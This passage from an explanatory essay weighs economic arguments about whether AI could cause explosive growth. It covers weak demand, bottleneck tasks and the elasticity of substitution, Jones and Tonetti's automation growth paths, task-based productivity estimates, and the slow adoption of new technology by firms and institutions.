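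A one-time speedup in research outside AI would also have a limited effect. Based on Bloom and colleagues' estimate, doubling research effort in every field would eventually make technology about 25% better than it would otherwise have been. That equals one extra percentage point of growth a year for about 22 years, a historic gain but far below explosive growth.

Explosive growth across the whole economy therefore requires AI to keep improving and to speed up work outside AI companies. Software research is unusually easy to speed up because computers can run many experiments quickly and score the results. Manufacturing, clinical trials and construction are slower. Even the simulation that reaches a singularity within six years assumes some automation in every other sector. American productivity figures show no sign of an economy-wide explosion so far.

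### Who would buy the output

Weak demand is not among Erdil and Besiroglu's nine objections. In growth models like theirs, all savings are invested, so owners who save most of their income speed up the explosion.

The earlier example of an economy run by machines shows why this assumption matters. Workers earn nothing, and $100 of machines can produce $40 of output a year. At first the owners consume half their income and firms invest the other half, so the economy grows 20% a year. Now suppose the owners consume only a quarter. If firms invest everything the owners save, investment rises from $20 to $30 and growth from 20% to 30%. If investment stays at $20, demand falls to $20/(1 − 0.25), or about $27, and a third of the machines stand idle.

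The first outcome is more likely while machines are this profitable. An investor who can earn 40% a year on new machines has a strong reason to buy them. Interest rates would probably be high too, so a central bank would have plenty of room to cut them if spending weakened. The lasting slump in Fornaro and Wolf's model occurs when interest rates are already close to zero. Gries and Naudé's model would still produce a shortage, because it leaves out investors' response to high returns.

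Explosive GDP growth does not depend on workers' consumption, because GDP also includes the machines that firms buy. But firms buy machines in order to sell something. A chip factory supplies a data centre, which supplies an AI company, whose customers may be other firms. At the end of the chain, somebody has to want the product for its own sake, such as an owner who wants to consume more or a government that wants a stronger army. Erdil and Besiroglu also mention AI systems that own property and decide what to consume.

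If investors began to doubt these buyers existed, they might stop ordering machines. Since investment would make up a large part of all spending, demand could then fall very quickly. Weak demand could interrupt explosive growth this way, perhaps more than once. But it would prevent explosive growth altogether only if it kept investment unprofitable for decades while AI made machines ever cheaper and more productive.

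## Bottleneck tasks and slow adoption as limits on growth

Growth can stay modest even if buyers want everything an economy makes. When production requires many different tasks, the ones AI cannot speed up limit total output. Firms may also take decades to use AI for the rest. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement about AI and growth to economists taking these limits much more seriously than AI researchers do.

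### How a few tasks can hold back the rest

A bottleneck task, which economists also call a weak link, is essential and hard to automate. If AI drew up every building plan for free, a construction firm could still finish only as many houses as its bricklayers could build.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, put the idea into a growth model. People do each task until firms automate it, and machines do it afterwards. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one, so plenty of one task's output makes up poorly for a lack of another's. If σ is 0.5 and all tasks have equal weight, the formula for total output becomes

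output = 1 / (average of 1/x across all tasks)

where *x* is the amount that the economy produces of each task.

Suppose people produce one unit of every task, so output is 1. If AI makes half of the tasks free and unlimited, 1/x drops to zero for those tasks and stays at one for the others. The average of 1/x is then one half, so output only doubles. If AI makes 90% of the tasks free and unlimited, the average is one tenth and output rises tenfold.

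This example assumes that people whose tasks become free do nothing else. Output rises much more if they can move to the tasks that remain:

| Share of tasks that AI makes free | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

Reality would probably lie between the two columns for some time, since a translator cannot become an electrician overnight.

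Neither column rules out explosive growth, since even a one-time increase counts if it happens quickly enough. If AI made 90% of tasks free over 15 years, output would grow by about 17% a year with idle workers and 36% a year with mobile ones. Bottleneck tasks limit how high output can rise, but the growth rate before output reaches that limit also depends on how quickly firms automate the other tasks.

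### Why more automation need not mean faster growth

Growth can stay the same for a very long time while machines take over more and more tasks. If firms automate 1% of the remaining human tasks each year and σ is 0.5, growth in the model of Aghion and colleagues settles at 2% a year, because the same number of workers can concentrate on fewer tasks. Growth would still be 2% after about 70 years, when firms would have automated half of all tasks, and after about 230 years, when they would have automated 90%.

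This model relies on Baumol's cost disease. Goods become cheaper when machines make them, and if people do not buy much more of them, their share of spending shrinks, with agriculture the standard example. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, labour still earns about two thirds of income even as people do a share of tasks that shrinks towards zero, because the tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

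### What full automation changes

In the table, automating the last 1% of tasks raises output by more than automating the first 99%. Erdil and Besiroglu also find that when tasks are complements, most of the gains come late. They think it is hard to construct a scenario where full automation is possible but does not cause explosive growth, because automating the final tasks removes the last bottlenecks. Machines can then produce more machines without human labor.

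Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, show that if some tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Their examples of work that people will probably do for decades include running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

In their model, fast growth can't last if even 3% of tasks are never automated, though output would still become much larger before growth slowed. Whether narrow AI rules out explosive growth therefore depends on how narrow it is. An AI that does 97% of tasks would still count as narrow because it can't do the rest, but it could cause a few decades of very fast growth before the remaining tasks held growth back.

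### Jones and Tonetti's growth paths

Jones and Tonetti base their forecasts on American history. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in several industries and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. According to its answers, machines did about 33% of tasks in the private business sector in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Combined with official data, these estimates imply that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

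If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, the sector would have lost at least 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). Better machines alone would have raised productivity only slightly, because people would still have been doing most of the work.

These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of past automation, which Jones and Tonetti themselves call a "heroic" measurement. If automation was only half as fast as estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

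They set σ at 0.3, arguing that estimates for capital and labour are mostly below one and that σ must be lower still. They also point to the share of income that pays for computers. It rose to about 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has become vastly more abundant. If computing replaced other inputs easily, its share should have risen as it became cheaper.

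Both of their forecasts also include AI speeding up research. In one, automation continues at its historical pace, and in the other, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Historical pace | Pace of the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth of income per person | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040 |
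| Income compared with steady growth | 13% higher in 2060 | infinite before 2060 if machines can do every task |

If automation continues at its historical pace, whether machines will eventually do every task makes almost no difference to growth forecasts for the next 75 years. The question could matter this century if AI progresses much faster than earlier machines did.

The long-run result is more fragile. In this model, growth explodes if

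people's own improvement + (automation rate)/(1−σ) > current GDP growth

At the historical pace, people improve by 0.5% a year, firms automate 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year and GDP grows by 3%. With σ at 0.3, the left side is about 2.9%, just below the threshold for explosive growth. Growth would still rise towards 19% a year, but extremely slowly. With σ at 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the left side would be 3.9%, and growth would eventually explode.

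Jones's talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (May 2026) updated the figures for the faster path to about 7% growth in 2030 and 13% in 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that even this is too slow and expects at least 30% by 2040, because firms will automate tasks earlier than Jones expects. They disagree mostly about when AI will be able to do the remaining tasks, and data on past machines cannot settle that.

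So far the American economy looks more like the slower path. The faster path starts with growth of 4.2% a year, while labour productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019.

### What happens if AI does all cognitive work

Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much output would rise if AI did certain tasks without limit and at no cost. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, and with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%. If AI did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, output would rise by 19% with σ at 0.3. Spread over 20 years, that gain would add less than one percentage point to annual growth.

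Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) uses the 19% figure to argue that AI will add only modestly to growth for now. But the calculation assumes the former cognitive workers stay idle. In the example, they earn as much in total as all other workers, so if they were equally productive in other jobs, they would double the labour available for the remaining human tasks. Output would then rise by about 48%. The calculation also holds technology fixed, so it excludes any new inventions by an unlimited supply of researchers.

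### Forecasts from tasks and cost savings

A simpler way to forecast productivity is to estimate how many tasks AI will affect and how much it will reduce costs in each. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first circulated in 2024) does this using a version of Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity in proportion to that part's size.

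Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect about 4.6% of tasks within ten years and reduce their costs by about 14%:

4.6% × 14% = 0.64% over ten years

That is about 0.06 percentage points a year. The number is small mainly because the estimate covers so few tasks. Even if AI made all of them free, productivity would rise by less than 5% in a decade.

Later estimates made with the same method are much larger. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's figure with one from the Anthropic Economic Index, which draws on records of how people use Claude. Filippucci, Gal and Schief, three OECD economists, combine measured gains on particular tasks with each industry's exposure to AI and a forecast of adoption. Jones and Tonetti cite another estimate by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's choices of data.

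| Estimate | Added productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.06 points |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief | 0.3 to 0.9 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points |
| Anthropic | 0.7 to 1.8 points |

The higher estimates require much larger inputs than Acemoglu's. If AI affected 25% of tasks and saved 30% in each, the gain would be 7.5% over ten years, or about 0.75 points a year. With 45% of tasks and savings of 40%, it would be about 1.8 points a year.

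The share of tasks has probably changed most. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates that AI could automate at least half of the activities in about 42% of current jobs. This is not directly comparable to Acemoglu's 4.6%, which includes only the tasks he expects AI to actually affect within ten years. But he chose that number before AI agents could do a day's work on a software project, and it now looks much too low as a limit on what AI can do. It could still turn out to be close to the share of tasks affected if firms adopt AI slowly enough.

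Even the highest estimate would leave American productivity growth at about 4% a year. The method could hardly yield an estimate of explosive growth, because it counts only one round of cost savings and leaves out faster research and new products. This makes it a poor test of whether growth can accelerate, though it is a good way to estimate the direct gains from AI over a decade.

### Why firms take so long to adopt new technology

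Useful technologies have often taken decades to spread. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as a source of power in the American economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. In Senate testimony, Rinehart (2026) said that factories did not finish switching to electricity until the 1940s. Electric lighting and personal computers each took about 30 years to reach half of households.

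Factories were slow to adopt electric power partly because a steam engine drove all the machines through a system of shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

Firms may also have to reorganise to benefit from AI. If an insurer's AI assesses claims in seconds but a manager still approves each one on Fridays, customers wait as long as before. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* relays the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's warning that measured productivity might dip at first, because firms put effort into reorganising before they see results. The essay argues that the United States is now coming out of this phase.

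Adoption also depends on a firm's size. Li, Qiu and Thompson (2025), in *AI and Scale*, model the fixed cost of automating a task, such as training a system to inspect products by camera. If the system costs $50,000 to train and saves $2 per product, it pays for itself only after 25,000 products. A large manufacturer might make that many in a week, while a workshop might never make that many. AI could therefore save money on each unit everywhere and still go unused in much of the economy.

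Official surveys showed AI use growing fast from a low starting point. The US Census Bureau found that 3.7% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023 and 9.7% did in August 2025. Such surveys count a firm that uses AI for one task the same as a firm that uses it for most of its work, so they are weak evidence of the share of tasks that AI does.

### Whether institutions set the pace

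Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think that how fast society changes will depend on how fast people and organisations change. In their example from medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. If discovery took four years and trials eight, instant discovery would cut the total only from twelve years to eight.

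They do not consider such limits fixed. If the clinical trial is the bottleneck, they ask how to make testing faster, for instance by simulating parts of it on computers. Their argument therefore gives less reason to expect permanently slow growth than the model in which some tasks can never be automated. A government that wanted the gains enough could reform its institutions, and countries that did so early would put pressure on the others.

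*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind invention. Self-driving cars fit this pattern. Jones notes that the US military held its race for driverless vehicles more than 20 years ago, in 2005.

Research itself may contain bottlenecks of this kind. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. If this gap persists, faster coding and experiments will speed up research less than they seem likely to, because people will still have to choose the questions and judge the answers. These were early results, however, and AI agents' abilities change within months.

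### Why AI agents might spread faster

AI agents differ from electric motors in ways that could shorten the delay. A firm can run them on computers it already owns, without waiting for a new building. An agent can often use the same software and follow the same written instructions as an employee, so the firm can hand over one task at a time before it reorganises anything. A general-purpose AI model also needs little or no training for each new task, which reduces the fixed cost in Li, Qiu and Thompson's model and makes automation worthwhile for smaller firms.

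Agents may also help with the reorganisation, by writing software that connects old systems or documenting how a department works. New companies can avoid much of that work by designing their processes around agents from the start, and can then take customers from firms that adapt slowly.

These are reasons to expect faster adoption, but there is little evidence yet of its effect on the economy. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the research, judged that coding agents such as Claude Code had arrived too recently to affect the data. Agents also don't remove some of the slowest steps. A hospital still needs someone who is legally responsible for a treatment, and a drug trial may still have to follow patients for five years.

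AI adoption will probably be uneven. Software companies may change within a few years, while health care, construction and government take much longer. If the slow industries make up a large part of the economy and people cannot easily do without them, total growth will be closer to their growth rate than to software's.

### How bottlenecks conflict with weak demand

The weak-demand and bottleneck arguments for modest growth rely on nearly opposite assumptions about σ. Gries and Naudé's weak-demand argument works best when σ is above one, because better AI then takes income from ordinary workers, who do all the consuming in the model. But when σ is above one, no task is essential, so there are no bottlenecks. When σ is below one, bottlenecks limit output, but better AI also tends to raise labour's share of income and with it consumer spending.

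The formulas of Aghion and colleagues show the difference. Suppose machines do half of all tasks and there are two machines per worker, and then the number of machines doubles:

| Labour's share of income | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 67% | 41% |
| Twice as many machines, same division of tasks | 80% | 33% |
| Twice as many machines, which now do 60% of tasks | 64% | 29% |

As in Gries and Naudé's model, labour's share of income can fall even with σ at 0.5 if firms automate further tasks quickly enough. The low American labour share is therefore no reason to prefer the demand argument to the bottleneck argument. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, while machines' share of tasks rose from 72% to 81%. They explain this with σ at 0.3.

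The last row for σ at 0.5 also shows that bottlenecks and weak demand can both limit growth for a while. If firms automate tasks quickly but some essential ones remain, labour's share can fall while bottlenecks hold back output. Demand might then fall short of even that limited output if owners save their gains and investment does not rise in response.

This combination cannot last if people do the bottleneck tasks. As everything else becomes abundant, buyers spend a growing share of their income on work that only people can do. In Jones and Tonetti's version with permanent human tasks, labour's share eventually approaches 100%, and consumers would be very unlikely to run short of money to spend. If machines eventually do those tasks too, labour's share falls to zero, but the bottleneck also disappears.

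Radiologists show how people in bottleneck jobs can gain. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. There are now more radiologists, and they are paid more. Jones's explanation is that they do more than read scans. He expects the opposite for drivers if AI takes over their whole job.

Scarce inputs and weak consumer spending could both keep limiting growth if the scarce input were something other than ordinary labour. AI cannot create more land or natural resources, as Conversable Economist points out. If land or energy became the main bottleneck, its owners would receive a growing share of income while workers' share fell. Both limits could then persist, but only if those owners neither spent nor invested what they earned.
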